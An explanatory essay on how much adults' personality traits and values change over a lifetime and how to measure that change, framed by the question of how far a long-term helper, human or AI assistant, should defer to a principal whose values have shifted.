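# How Much Adults' Values and Personality Change Across a Lifetime

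## Traits, values and being the same person over time

Adults' personalities and values keep changing, and how much they change matters to anyone who acts for another person over many years. For example, a woman of 30 appoints a helper to manage her money and paperwork for the rest of her life. She has no religion and likes to make up her own mind. She gives a tenth of her income to environmental charities and tells the helper to keep those gifts going whatever happens. At 60 she belongs to a strict religious community, and she tells the helper to stop the gifts and sign her savings over to the community's elders, an instruction she would have rejected at 30. She is of sound mind and nobody has pressured her.

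She is the helper's principal, meaning the person on whose behalf another person or an AI assistant acts. Most helpers would probably obey her and, if asked why, would say that it is her money and she hired them. This is identity-based deference, which means following someone's present wishes because they are the same person who first gave the authority. The helper's authority comes from an agreement with a woman of 30, and the woman of 60 can give orders under it only because she is the same person.

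When a person changes little, someone acting on her behalf can follow her present wishes without betraying her past ones. If she moves her account to another bank, or replaces one charity with a similar one, her younger self would not have objected. After a great change, her present and past wishes can conflict, and saying "she is the same person" doesn't settle which to follow, because her younger self might have disputed exactly that. The helper could instead reason that a competent adult may run her own life, whoever she used to be. That justifies following her present wishes about where she lives and what she eats, but it is a weaker reason to set aside an instruction her younger self gave in order to bind her later choices.

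Human helpers seldom meet the problem in its full form, since they forget, retire and grow old alongside the people they serve. An AI assistant that kept its records of a user for decades could still hold the exact words of the instructions from age 30 when the user was 60 or 80. Numbers matter too. If a drastic change came to one user in a thousand each year, then among ten million users it would come about 27 times a day. A helper with one employer can wait and see whether the case ever arises, but a developer who writes one policy for ten million people cannot, and needs some idea of the rate. (AI researchers have begun to study how systems should treat preferences that change, and their work belongs with the later discussion of assistants.)

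### Personality traits

To say how much someone has changed, we need to describe what they were like before. Psychologists have two well-developed ways of describing people, by their traits and by their values. A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. The standard set of broad traits is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

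*The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, by the psychologists Soto and John, presents a questionnaire of 60 short statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The full list appears in EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2*, an entry in an online collection of survey measures. The statements describe being curious about many different things, for openness; being dependable and steady, for conscientiousness; being outgoing and sociable, for extraversion; being compassionate and soft-hearted, for agreeableness; and worrying a lot, for neuroticism. Each trait has twelve statements, and half of them describe its opposite, so agreeing that one is relaxed and handles stress well lowers the neuroticism score. This balance cancels out some people's habit of agreeing with every statement.

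Two of the trait names are misleading. Neuroticism is a general tendency to feel emotions such as anxiety and sadness, and a high score is not a diagnosis. Openness is an interest in ideas, art and new experiences, though non-psychologists often take it to mean sociability. Soto and John renamed the two traits "negative emotionality" and "open-mindedness" for these reasons, but the older names are still common.

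The Big Five also leave out a good deal. Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), in *Personality Trait Stability and Change*, organize their review around the five traits but point out that some traits fit the scheme badly, and that personality also includes motives, values and the stories people tell about their own lives. The omission could be serious in the example, because the woman may have been a dependable, sociable worrier at both 30 and 60. Her trait scores might then barely change, even though she now devotes all that dependability to the congregation.

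### Basic values

The most widely used account of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines basic values as broad goals that guide a person's life, such as security or benevolence. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz distinguishes values from attitudes and norms by how broadly they apply. A value such as honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns a particular object or situation. A person can therefore change their mind about a tax or a political party without changing their basic values.

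In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives ten values from three universal requirements of human life: meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. Conformity, for example, comes from any group's need to restrain impulses that would hurt its members, while self-direction comes from an individual's need for mastery and independence. The table lists the ten values in their order around a circle, so the last row is also next to the first.

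| Value | Central goal | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking for oneself and choosing one's own course | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
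| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Curbing impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and care for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

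The farther apart two values are around the circle, the more they conflict. Neighboring values rest on similar motives. Achievement sits next to power, for example, because people who seek personal success often gain authority over others. Stimulation is opposite tradition because seeking novelty tends to undermine old customs, and achievement is opposite benevolence because seeking success for oneself can get in the way of helping others. Schwartz (2022) observes that people do pursue opposed values, but through different acts and at different times. Conformity and tradition share one wedge of the circle because both subordinate the self to external expectations. Tradition lies farther out because it conflicts more sharply with the values across from it.

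Two axes summarize the arrangement. One runs from openness to change, which covers independence and readiness for new experience, to conservation, which covers order, self-restriction and resistance to change. (Conservation here doesn't mean protecting nature, which falls under universalism.) The other runs from self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own success and dominance, to self-transcendence, concern for the welfare of others. Hedonism shares elements of both openness and self-enhancement, although Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues classify it under openness in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*

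The woman has moved a long way from openness toward conservation on one axis, but she may hardly have moved on the axis between self-enhancement and self-transcendence, since she gives her money away at both ages.

Her change is also a change in how she ranks her values. In Schwartz's theory, people hold all ten values to some degree but differ in the order of importance they give them. In one of the questionnaires, respondents read short portraits of imaginary people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. Because some respondents say nearly every portrait is like them, researchers adjust for each respondent's average answer. The adjusted scores show how much a value matters to that person relative to the others. The woman of 60 may still care about forests and thinking for herself, but she now ranks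 both below custom and obedience, and this ranking determines which value she follows when they conflict.

### How a trait differs from a value

Traits describe people, whereas values motivate them. *Personality Traits and Personal Values* (Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi) illustrates the difference with creativity. A person has the trait only if they tend to think and act creatively, but they can value creativity and wish they had more of it without ever producing anything. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction with kindness, which can be a pattern of behavior or a goal someone cares about.

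Some researchers doubt that traits and values are deeply distinct. They treat values as expressions of underlying traits, so that a naturally creative child comes to value creativity. Parks-Leduc and colleagues note that the influence could also run the other way. For example, someone who values benevolence may look after younger siblings so often that caring becomes a trait. Even if traits come first, culture and upbringing also help shape values, so trait and value scores are not interchangeable.

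When a principal's values change, a helper tends to see it in the content of the instructions, because they express what the principal wants. A change in personality may affect only how the principal behaves. For example, a principal who has grown more anxious may telephone twice as often but ask for the same things.

### Psychological connectedness

Both kinds of change reduce psychological connectedness, which consists of the direct links of memory, intention, belief, desire and character between a person at one time and at another. Connectedness comes in degrees, because these links can be many or few, strong or weak. The woman of 60 remembers hiring the helper, which is one link, but she no longer intends what she intended that day or holds many of the beliefs and desires she had then.

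Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) distinguishes connectedness, which consists of direct psychological links such as memories, from continuity, which needs only an unbroken chain of such links. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* retells an example from Thomas Reid. A young officer remembers stealing fruit as a boy. As an old general, he remembers his deeds as an officer but has forgotten the fruit. No direct memory links the general to the boy, but they are linked indirectly through the officer. Continuity therefore survives almost any change that happens gradually enough. A woman could change little from each year to the next and still, after thirty years, hold values her younger self would have hated.

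Bodily identity survives even more change. On the biological view of personal identity, a person at 60 is whoever continues the same biological life as the person at 30, however much their character has changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this view tend to agree that psychological relations matter more for ethical purposes, so they need not disagree with Parfit about the helper's problem. Legal identity is just as durable, and the woman's birth certificate, debts and savings remain hers whatever she comes to believe. A friend who says that she is not the woman they used to know means that little of what they knew in her is left, not that she is literally someone else.

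It is harder to say whether weak connectedness should change what a helper does, as Parfit's best-known example shows. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later begs her to, and asks her to regard a husband without those ideals as someone else. His ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document. Most people believe that someone who was made a promise can always release the person who made it, unless something such as addiction or extreme pain clouds their judgment, and nothing clouds the husband's. Parfit argues that the wife may still feel bound if she thinks the young man she made the promise to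 no longer exists, much as nobody can release her from a promise to a dead friend to look after his children.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same story. If connectedness matters most, the wife may no longer be bound by her promise, presumably because the man she made it to no longer exists. A great change can therefore cast doubt on deference based on identity without settling whose wishes the helper should follow instead.

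A carefully worded promise would help a little. Parfit points out that one can promise to help someone "and all your later selves", and then no change in that person undoes the promise. Binding one's own later selves is harder, because it is plausible that people can bind only their present selves. So at 30 the woman could oblige her helper to serve whoever she became, but it is less clear that she could oblige the woman she would be at 60 to keep paying for the forests.

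Critics question whether connectedness measures what matters. People often change on purpose. Someone who sets out at 30 to become more patient and succeeds has weakened a link with their past, but few would say they were no longer the same person. Continuity handles such cases better. Parfit left open how much each relation should count, and claimed only that certain moral conclusions become more plausible if identity consists in relations that come in degrees.

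Evidence can help to estimate how often the problem arises. The first step is to set a threshold for a large change, meaning a change in values or character that raises doubt about whether connectedness is still strong enough. The next is to separate real change from measurement error, and then to count how many people pass the threshold in long-term studies of traits, values and convictions. Religious conversion and radicalization need separate counts. After an adjustment for what is known about the particular person, such as their age, the result is the share of adults who change that much within a given number of years.

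## Deciding how much change is too much

The share of adults who change a lot depends on how much change counts as a lot. If the threshold is too low, almost everyone who reaches 60 will pass it, and if it is too high, only people with severe brain disease will.

### Counting connections

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) says that a person today might have several thousand direct psychological connections to the same person yesterday or, in an extreme case, only one. He accepts that nobody can define precisely how many are enough, but suggests that there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. He calls this strong connectedness. If 4,000 connections normally survived from one day to the next (an invented figure), a person would need to keep at least 2,000.

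The rule may work for consecutive days, but it fails over decades. Parfit remarks that he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier, because he has many memories of yesterday and few from that time. This doesn't undermine his theory, since identity needs only continuity, but it makes the rule useless as a threshold for large change. A man who kept every conviction he had at 40 would still fail the test at 60 because he had forgotten most of his earlier days.

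Connections are also hard to count. We could defensibly say that the woman in the example changed one belief when she became religious (that there is no God) or hundreds (including her beliefs about prayer, food, death and the authority of elders). Parfit concedes in an endnote that there are many ways to count, and that some connections should weigh more than others, especially those that differ from person to person. All English speakers remember how to speak English, so that memory should count for little. But he supplies no weights, so almost any convert could pass or fail depending on the weights chosen.

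Parfit's own example of the young Russian socialist, who makes his wife promise to hold him to his plan to give away his land, relies on the importance of the connections lost rather than their number. In middle age the husband presumably still remembers his youth and his wedding, so many connections survive. But he has lost his ideals, which he singled out in advance when he told his wife, "I regard my ideals as essential to me." The wording of the promise alone cannot bind her. Parfit compares a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Similarly, the woman of 30 didn't settle the matter by telling her helper to keep the gifts going whatever happened.

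Parfit says such a case would be rare, but gives no evidence on how often it happens. He also considers the worry that people could invent new selves for their own convenience. A bank robber might say in the afternoon that only his past self had robbed the bank that morning, and others could plausibly reply that he robbed it. A threshold agreed in advance would leave less room for such excuses.

Any threshold will still be somewhat arbitrary. Parfit imagines a long series of cases in which surgeons replace slightly more of someone's body and mind each time. We could choose a point at which the result counts as a different person, but the cases on either side would be almost identical, so the choice could not justify treating them very differently. Most of his moral claims use a sliding scale. He argues that a convict deserves less punishment the more weakly he is connected to the person he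 was at the time of the crime. A 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20 may deserve none. Counting the people who have changed too much requires a threshold, but a helper's deference could weaken gradually, so people just on either side of the threshold need not be treated differently.

### What makes someone seem like a different person

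Experiments on ordinary people's judgments are one way to weigh the connections. In one of the five experiments in *The essential moral self* (2014), Strohminger and Nichols had 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Each participant read one of five endings, in which Jim either thinks and acts as before or has lost his ability to recognize objects, his memories, his desires or his conscience. Participants then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he could not recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Only the loss of conscience moved the average past the neutral midpoint of 4, to slight disagreement.

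In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait. They rated the result from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (completely different). In the experiment closest to ordinary life, 79 participants imagined meeting a friend they had known at 25 and had not seen for 40 years. They rated how far each of 56 changes would alter the friend's "true self", again from 0% to 100%.

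| Kind of change | After a pill | In an old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Basic cognition, such as attention | – | 38% |
| Memory | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

Moral traits also came first in the two remaining experiments, in which people judged what would survive if a soul moved into another body or a person were reborn. In the rebirth experiment, people chose between pairs of traits. They picked honesty 89% of the time and creativity, the most popular trait with little moral content, 47% of the time.

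Scores varied widely around the average within each category. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53%, but losing memories of commuting to work scored 22%. Religious piety scored 52%, the lowest of the moral traits in the pill experiment, whereas an old friend becoming spiritual scored 64%. The woman's conversion might therefore strike her old friends as a deep change even if she were as honest and kind as ever. But participants did not say at what score the friend would become someone else, or whether anyone should stop following that friend's instructions.

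Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then studied real changes. They used online support groups to recruit 248 relatives, mostly spouses, of people with one of three diseases. The behavioral form of frontotemporal dementia damages empathy, honesty and self-restraint. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement, so it served as a comparison. The relatives reported the patient's symptoms, how much 15 moral and 15 non-moral traits had changed, and whether the patient still seemed to be the same person.

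Relatives rated how much the patient was "still the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life to about the same extent, so severity doesn't explain the order. When Strohminger and Nichols analyzed all the symptoms together, moral change was by far the best predictor of seeming like a different person, with a standardized coefficient of 0.73. The coefficient for language problems was 0.15, and the one for memory loss was close to zero.

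The result for memory is uncertain. Among the Alzheimer's families alone, moral change was again the only statistically reliable predictor, but the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, and a sample of 114 families could easily miss an effect of that size. The same relative also rated both the moral change and the loss of identity, at a single time, and a relative who already feels that the patient is a different person may judge the patient's morals more harshly. Still, moral change mattered most in both the real and the imagined cases. Seeming like a different person would be a high threshold for too much change, because even the families facing frontotemporal dementia answered, on average, in the middle of the scale.

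### Change for the worse

Most of these patients had changed for the worse, which may have affected the answers. The classic case is Phineas Gage, a railroad foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848. According to a story that may be partly myth, he became so coarse and unreliable that friends called him "no longer Gage". Philosophers have usually taken the story to show that a big enough change seems to end a person's identity. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, tested whether the direction of the change also matters.

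Tobia gave 140 people one of two versions of the story. In one, a kind man becomes cruel after the accident, and in the other, a cruel man becomes kind. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person). The average was 3.26 when the man became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, although the change was equally large. Tobia repeated the test on another 140 people, using Parfit's Russian. The average was 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for a reversed one, in which the young man wants to keep the land and the old man wants to give it away.

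*Personal Identity*, by Shoemaker and Tobia, reports that Molouki and Bartels found the same asymmetry when they described changes in morality, personality, preferences, experiences or memories to participants. For each kind of change, participants saw more continuity when it was an improvement, and the difference was largest for morality.

These judgments may not be about identity. Tobia suggests that "no longer Gage" could be an exaggeration, like "I am not myself today." He designed his question to exclude such loose talk by presenting two characters, one who thinks Phineas has changed and one who thinks Phineas has ceased to exist and someone else has taken his place. On average, people leaned toward "the same person" in all four versions. Remarks like "no longer Gage" may therefore describe a loss of similarity. This matters little here, because the helper's problem arises from weak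 connectedness.

It would be more damaging if the judgments expressed disapproval. Shoemaker and Tobia describe an experiment by Newman, Bloom and Knobe about Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Only liberal participants thought the attraction was part of Mark's true self. Similarly, the woman's fellow believers may say she has finally become herself, while her friends from the environmental movement say they have lost her. A helper who relied on such reactions would tend to obey people who had converted to causes the helper liked and resist those who had converted to other causes.

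Researchers also disagree about how much morality matters to judgments of identity. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose ran three studies that varied both a character's moral qualities and his purpose in life. One was about Stanley, a gifted hacker of bad character who has an accident. They found that losing his purpose directly affected judgments of a character's identity, but losing his moral character did not. If they are right, people may care most about whether someone still pursues the same purpose.

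### The person's own view

Outsiders might be the wrong people to ask how much change is too much. Psychologists can also measure how connected people feel to their past and future selves, for example by asking them to pick the pair of overlapping circles that best shows how similar they feel to themselves in ten years. According to Shoemaker and Tobia, Bartels and Rips found that people prefer to receive benefits before a large drop in connectedness and to bear burdens after it. They treat a much-changed future self a little like someone else. People may also apply different standards to themselves than to others, and Strohminger and Nichols suspect that moral values count for somewhat less when people judge their own identity.

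People may also be poor at predicting how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personality, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. People predicted less change than people ten years older reported. For example, 30-year-olds expected to change less by 40 than 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30. The researchers concluded that people at every age tend to think they have already become the person they will remain.

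Critics question whether this is an illusion. The comparison is between predictions and memories, and people may remember more change than happened, particularly if they like to think they have improved. People might also predict little change without expecting to stay the same. Someone who thinks they could become either more or less religious, but doesn't know which, may reasonably give their present position as their best guess.

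If the illusion is real, it is unclear what the helper should conclude from it. The woman of 30 probably didn't imagine joining a strict community when she said "whatever happens", so one could argue that her instruction shouldn't apply to a case she never seriously considered. One could also argue that she had no reason to mention a change she would have found unthinkable, so her silence about it was not permission.

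The helper's answer may also depend on when she asks. At 60 she may feel no break and see her earlier life as leading to her faith. In the online *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, Jennifer Rowe suggests that people might more readily see the changed Gage as the same man if he consciously embraced his new character. But the Russian husband may also embrace his new views, which is what he feared as a young man. Asking only the later self would make almost every sincere change of heart acceptable. It would be more useful to ask people early which commitments they consider central, as the young Russian told his wife his, and to compare their later conduct with their answers.

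### Three workable thresholds

One option is to count a change as large if someone moves at least one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread, along the axis between openness to change and conservation. Someone who started at the average and moved that far would pass about a third of the population. Researchers can apply this threshold to any survey that asks the same people about their values twice, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of the change. It would probably include the woman in the example. But it would exclude someone who left one strict sect for its bitterest rival, if that person ranked tradition and conformity as highly as before, as they might, while condemning what they once preached. It would wrongly include a man who came to care much more about security after having children, if his younger self had expected this and would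 have been glad of it. It would also include some people who had hardly changed but answered the questionnaire carelessly one of the two times.

Another threshold is the reversal of a central commitment, when someone rejects or works against a cause, faith or principle around which they once organized their life. This comes closest to the Russian's own standard, and it suits the helper's problem best because a reversal puts a person's old and new instructions in conflict. Surveys of religion and politics make some reversals fairly easy to count. They would record that the woman had joined a religion, but probably not that she had given up on the forests, the commitment her instruction protected. This threshold misses changes of temperament and convictions that fade without turning into their opposites. It also wrongly includes changes of label, such as a man who converts in order to marry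 and otherwise lives as before.

The experiments most directly support drawing the line where people who knew someone well at both times agree that the person has lost moral traits such as honesty, loyalty or compassion. To limit the effect of disapproval, one could ask about particular conduct, such as whether the woman still keeps her promises, and question people who disagree with each other about her new beliefs. This threshold would still miss her case if she were as honest and compassionate at 60 as at 30, even though her two instructions contradict each other. Frontotemporal dementia would meet the threshold more clearly than most conversions, but the helper would have to find out whether the patient can still make decisions before asking whose wishes to follow.

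## Measuring change and removing measurement error

If a person's score moves by one standard deviation between two surveys, they may have changed, or they may only have been tired on one of the days. To estimate how many people really change, we need to choose a measure of change and then work out how much of the apparent change is error.

### Four measures of change

Psychologists measure change in four ways, which can give different results for the same people. Suppose five people take a test of openness at 30 and again at 60.

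| Person | Openness at 30 | Openness at 60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Carla | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Dev | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Ella | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Mean-level change is the change in the group's average score, and it shows whether people typically become more or less open as they age. The average here is 50 both times, so there is no mean-level change.

Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at the two times, and it measures how closely they keep their places relative to one another. The correlation here is .60 because Ben and Dev have swapped places and the others have kept theirs. If all five had gained 10 points instead, the correlation would have been 1, even though everyone had changed.

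Individual-level change is how far one person's score moves. Ben's and Dev's scores each moved 20 points, or about 1.4 standard deviations, and the other three people's scores didn't move.

Profile stability is how far the pattern of high and low scores within one person stays the same, so measuring it requires scores on several traits. Carla's openness stayed at 50, but suppose her conscientiousness fell from 70 to 60 and her extraversion from 60 to 30, while her agreeableness rose from 40 to 70 and her neuroticism from 30 to 40. The correlation between her five scores at age 30 and her five scores at age 60 is 0, although a study that measured only openness would have found no change.

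In *Are Some People More Consistent?*, Wright and Jackson (2022) sort the four measures by whether they describe a population or an individual, and by whether they are absolute or relative to something else, such as other people or the person's other traits.

A helper wants to know how likely a particular principal is to change a great deal, which depends on individual-level change. Mean-level change doesn't measure this because increases in some people cancel out decreases in others. Noba's *Personality Stability and Change*, a teaching text, gives the example of a woman who becomes much more easily stressed in her 30s and 40s while the average person becomes calmer.

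Real groups can also look stable on one measure and changed on another. In *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022) followed American college students for a year and a half. They found no steady change in the average of any Big Five trait, but about half the students' trait profiles changed by more than simulated measurement error would explain. When they counted only changes in the profile's shape, ignoring its overall height and spread, the figure was 35%.

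Such percentages depend heavily on the questionnaire. Wright and Jackson compared the first two surveys in each of four national panels, studies that question the same people repeatedly. They found changes of shape beyond measurement error in 17% of Germans and 60% of Dutch people, even though the German surveys were four years apart and the Dutch ones less than two on average. The Dutch are unlikely to change so much faster than Germans.

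### From a correlation to a share of people

Many long-term studies report only a correlation, but we can convert it into an estimate of individual-level change. If scores are equally spread out at both times, then, in units of that spread,

standard deviation of individual change = √(2(1 − r)),

where r is the correlation. For the five people above, r is .60, so the formula gives √0.80, or 0.89. Their scores have a standard deviation of 14.1 points, so their changes should have one of 12.6 points, and they do.

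In a large study with a correlation of .70, the formula gives a typical change of √0.60, or 0.77 standard deviations. A change of one standard deviation is therefore 1/0.77 = 1.29 times the typical change. If the changes follow a bell curve centered on zero, about 20% of people change at least that much in either direction.

Much of that 20% is error. Reliability is the share of the differences in a questionnaire's scores that is not measurement error, so a reliability of .80 means that 20% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is noise. Fresh noise at the second survey lowers the correlation even if nobody has changed. To correct for this, we divide the observed correlation by the reliability, or by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities if they differ:

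corrected correlation = .70 / .80 = .875.

The standard deviation of change is now √(2 × 0.125) = 0.50, measured in standard deviations of people's true scores. Only about 5% of people change by at least one standard deviation of true scores, which is twice the standard deviation of change. The standard deviation of true scores is about a tenth smaller than that of observed scores, so only about 2.5% of people change by at least one standard deviation of observed scores. In this example, two-thirds of the variance in apparent change was measurement error.

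The answer is very sensitive to reliability, as the table shows for the same observed correlation of .70.

| Reliability | Corrected correlation | Share moving more than one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | .70 | 20% |
| .90 | .78 | 13% |
| .80 | .875 | 5% |
| .75 | .93 | under 1% |
| .70 | 1.00 | none |

The correction has the opposite effect on averages, making the estimated change larger. Random errors mostly cancel out in a group's average, but they widen the spread of scores, so a change in the average looks smaller when measured in standard deviations. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) therefore divide their estimates by the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of .80, a mean-level change of 0.20 standard deviations becomes 0.22.

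Assuming that changes follow a bell curve is riskier. A corrected correlation of .875 would also result if one person in 16 moved two standard deviations, half of them up and half down, and everyone else stayed the same. Under the bell curve, only about one person in 16,000 would move that far. So the formula is a reasonable guide to moderate changes, but if most people hardly change and a few change completely, it could badly underestimate the number of very large changes.

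### The Reliable Change Index

A corrected correlation estimates how many people changed but cannot identify them. Therapists want to know about the patient in front of them, so Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out a Reliable Change Index, which compares the change in one person's score with the changes that error alone would produce:

index = (second score − first score) / (SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability)).

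The denominator is the standard error of the difference, which is how widely changes in score would spread if nobody had really changed. An index beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur in only 5% of people who had stayed the same. In Jacobson and Truax's invented example, the standard deviation is 7.5 and the reliability is .80, so the standard error is 4.74. A patient whose score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 15/4.74 = 3.16 and counts as changed.

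At that reliability, a score has to move 1.96 × √2 × √0.20 = 1.24 standard deviations to count as reliable change. Someone who had truly changed by exactly one standard deviation would meet that threshold only about 35% of the time. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports that between 74% and 96% of students, depending on the trait, showed no reliable change over six years of study, but those figures include everyone who really changed but by too little to meet the threshold.

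Evans (2025), in *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)*, calls the way people use the index suspect. McAleavey, in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, argues that it is inadequate for many of its uses. According to the article's 2023 supplement, the index has a 17% chance of detecting a true change equal to the standard error of the difference, which is 0.63 standard deviations at a reliability of .80. When it does detect such a change, the measured change is on average about 2.5 times the true one, because only people whose measurement errors exaggerated their change pass the cut-off.

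Blampied, in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, defends the index as a way to study individuals instead of group averages. That is a good reason for a therapist to use it, but counting the people who exceed its cutoff is a poor way to estimate how common large changes are. Among 1,000 people who had not changed, about 50 would exceed it through measurement error alone, and if large changes are rare, these false positives could outnumber the real cases.

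### Other errors that look like change

Someone who fills in a questionnaire during a bad month may describe themselves as anxious, unsociable and disorganized. Correcting for reliability doesn't always remove this error. Researchers often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well people's answers to different questions agree on one occasion. A bad mood can push all the answers the same way, so they still agree.

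A third survey can show when a passing mood shifted someone's score, because the score later goes back. In *The base-rate and longer-term relevance of year-to-year change*, Roemer, Lechner and colleagues tested 7,005 Germans every year for up to six years. About 20% changed by a standard deviation or more from one year to the next, with as many going up as down. Much of this change faded in later years, but some lasted, particularly after large drops. Multiplying the 20% yearly rate by 30 years, which gives an average of six large changes per person, would therefore overstate lasting change.

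*Stability and Change in Lower-Order Personality Traits in a Representative Swiss Sample* estimates an average one-year correlation of .88 for the Big Five. It uses structural equation models, which can separate a trait from measurement error. At that correlation, the formula above implies that about 4% of people would change by more than one standard deviation in a year.

Retesting people after an interval too short for their personalities to change gives a better estimate of reliability because it counts moods as error. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019), a study spanning 50 years, used a separate short-term sample for this purpose, but it had only 38 people. With so few, an estimated reliability of .80 could easily reflect a true value anywhere from .65 to .89, which covers most of the table above.

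Short questionnaires make the problem worse. Large surveys have little room for personality questions, and *Personality Traits and Further Training* uses a version with two or three per trait. Its alphas range from .35 for agreeableness to .66 for extraversion. If .35 were the true reliability, someone's agreeableness would have to change by 2.2 standard deviations to count as reliable change under the Reliable Change Index. The correction can also produce impossible correlations above 1. For example, an observed correlation of .50 divided by .35 is 1.43. Such a result suggests that alpha has underestimated the reliability, perhaps because the two or three questions were chosen to cover different sides of the trait.

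People can also seem to have changed because a study switched raters, for example if a woman describes herself at 30 and her husband describes her at 60. *The Prospective Predictive Power of Parent-Reported Personality Traits and Facets* compares teenage girls' ratings of themselves with their parents' ratings of them at the same time. The correlations range from .38 for agreeableness to .63 for extraversion. If we mistook the two sets of ratings for surveys taken years apart, between 25% and 37% of the girls would seem to have changed by more than one standard deviation, depending on the trait. Researchers can detect this problem by asking both raters for a rating on one of the occasions.

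Dropout creates a different problem, because the people who change most may be the most likely to leave a study. The woman who joined a strict religious community might well stop answering surveys. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, 150 of the 259 students took part in the fourth survey. If, to use invented rates, 5% of those who stayed and 15% of those who left had changed greatly, the rate among all 259 would be about 9%, not the 5% seen in those who stayed. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2021), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, found that leaving out people who miss later surveys can hide a decline in stability in old age. Researchers can check whether the people who left differed from the rest at the start, but not what happened to them afterward.

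Comparing today's 30-year-olds with today's 60-year-olds cannot separate the effects of age from those of generation. Replication Index's *Open-SOEP* (2019), an analysis of a German panel, found that agreeableness fell slightly between 2005 and 2013, by 0.09 standard deviations. The oldest generation was still the most agreeable, with a moderate difference of 0.38 standard deviations between generations, so comparing age groups alone would have suggested that people grow more agreeable with age.

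Following the same people removes that confusion but doesn't separate the effects of aging from those of historical events, since everyone who ages eight years also lives through the same eight years of history. Roemer, Bonner and colleagues point out in *Beyond age and generations* that a person's age is always the current year minus their year of birth, so no analysis can separate the effects of all three without further assumptions. This matters less to a helper than to a psychologist, because a principal who has become more cautious has changed even if the cause was hard times rather than age.

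A more serious problem is that scores can change only because people understand the questions differently. As talk about mental health becomes more common, someone who would once have denied worrying a lot may admit to it, without worrying any more than before. One warning sign is a shift in answers to one question but not to others about the same trait. *Personality Development Across the Life Span* (Lucas and Donnellan, 2011) tested whether the questions measured traits the same way over time and across age groups before comparing the scores of 20,434 Germans. But such tests can miss a shift that affects all the questions about a trait equally.

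### Self-reports and reports by others

Most of this evidence comes from people describing themselves. Nguyen and colleagues also asked people close to the students, mostly friends and relatives, to rate them repeatedly. The two sets of ratings agreed well at the start, and the friends and relatives also reported changed profiles in about half the students. But there was no reliable correlation, for any trait, between how much students thought they had changed and how much the other person thought they had.

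Noise could explain much of this. In the earlier example, with a reliability of .80 and a correlation of .70, only a third of the variance in apparent change was real. Two people who saw the same real change would report changes that correlated at only about .33, and there is probably less real change to see over a year and a half. Nguyen and colleagues mention a study that surveyed 1,630 older adults about every six and a half years and found strong agreement between the two kinds of report over time.

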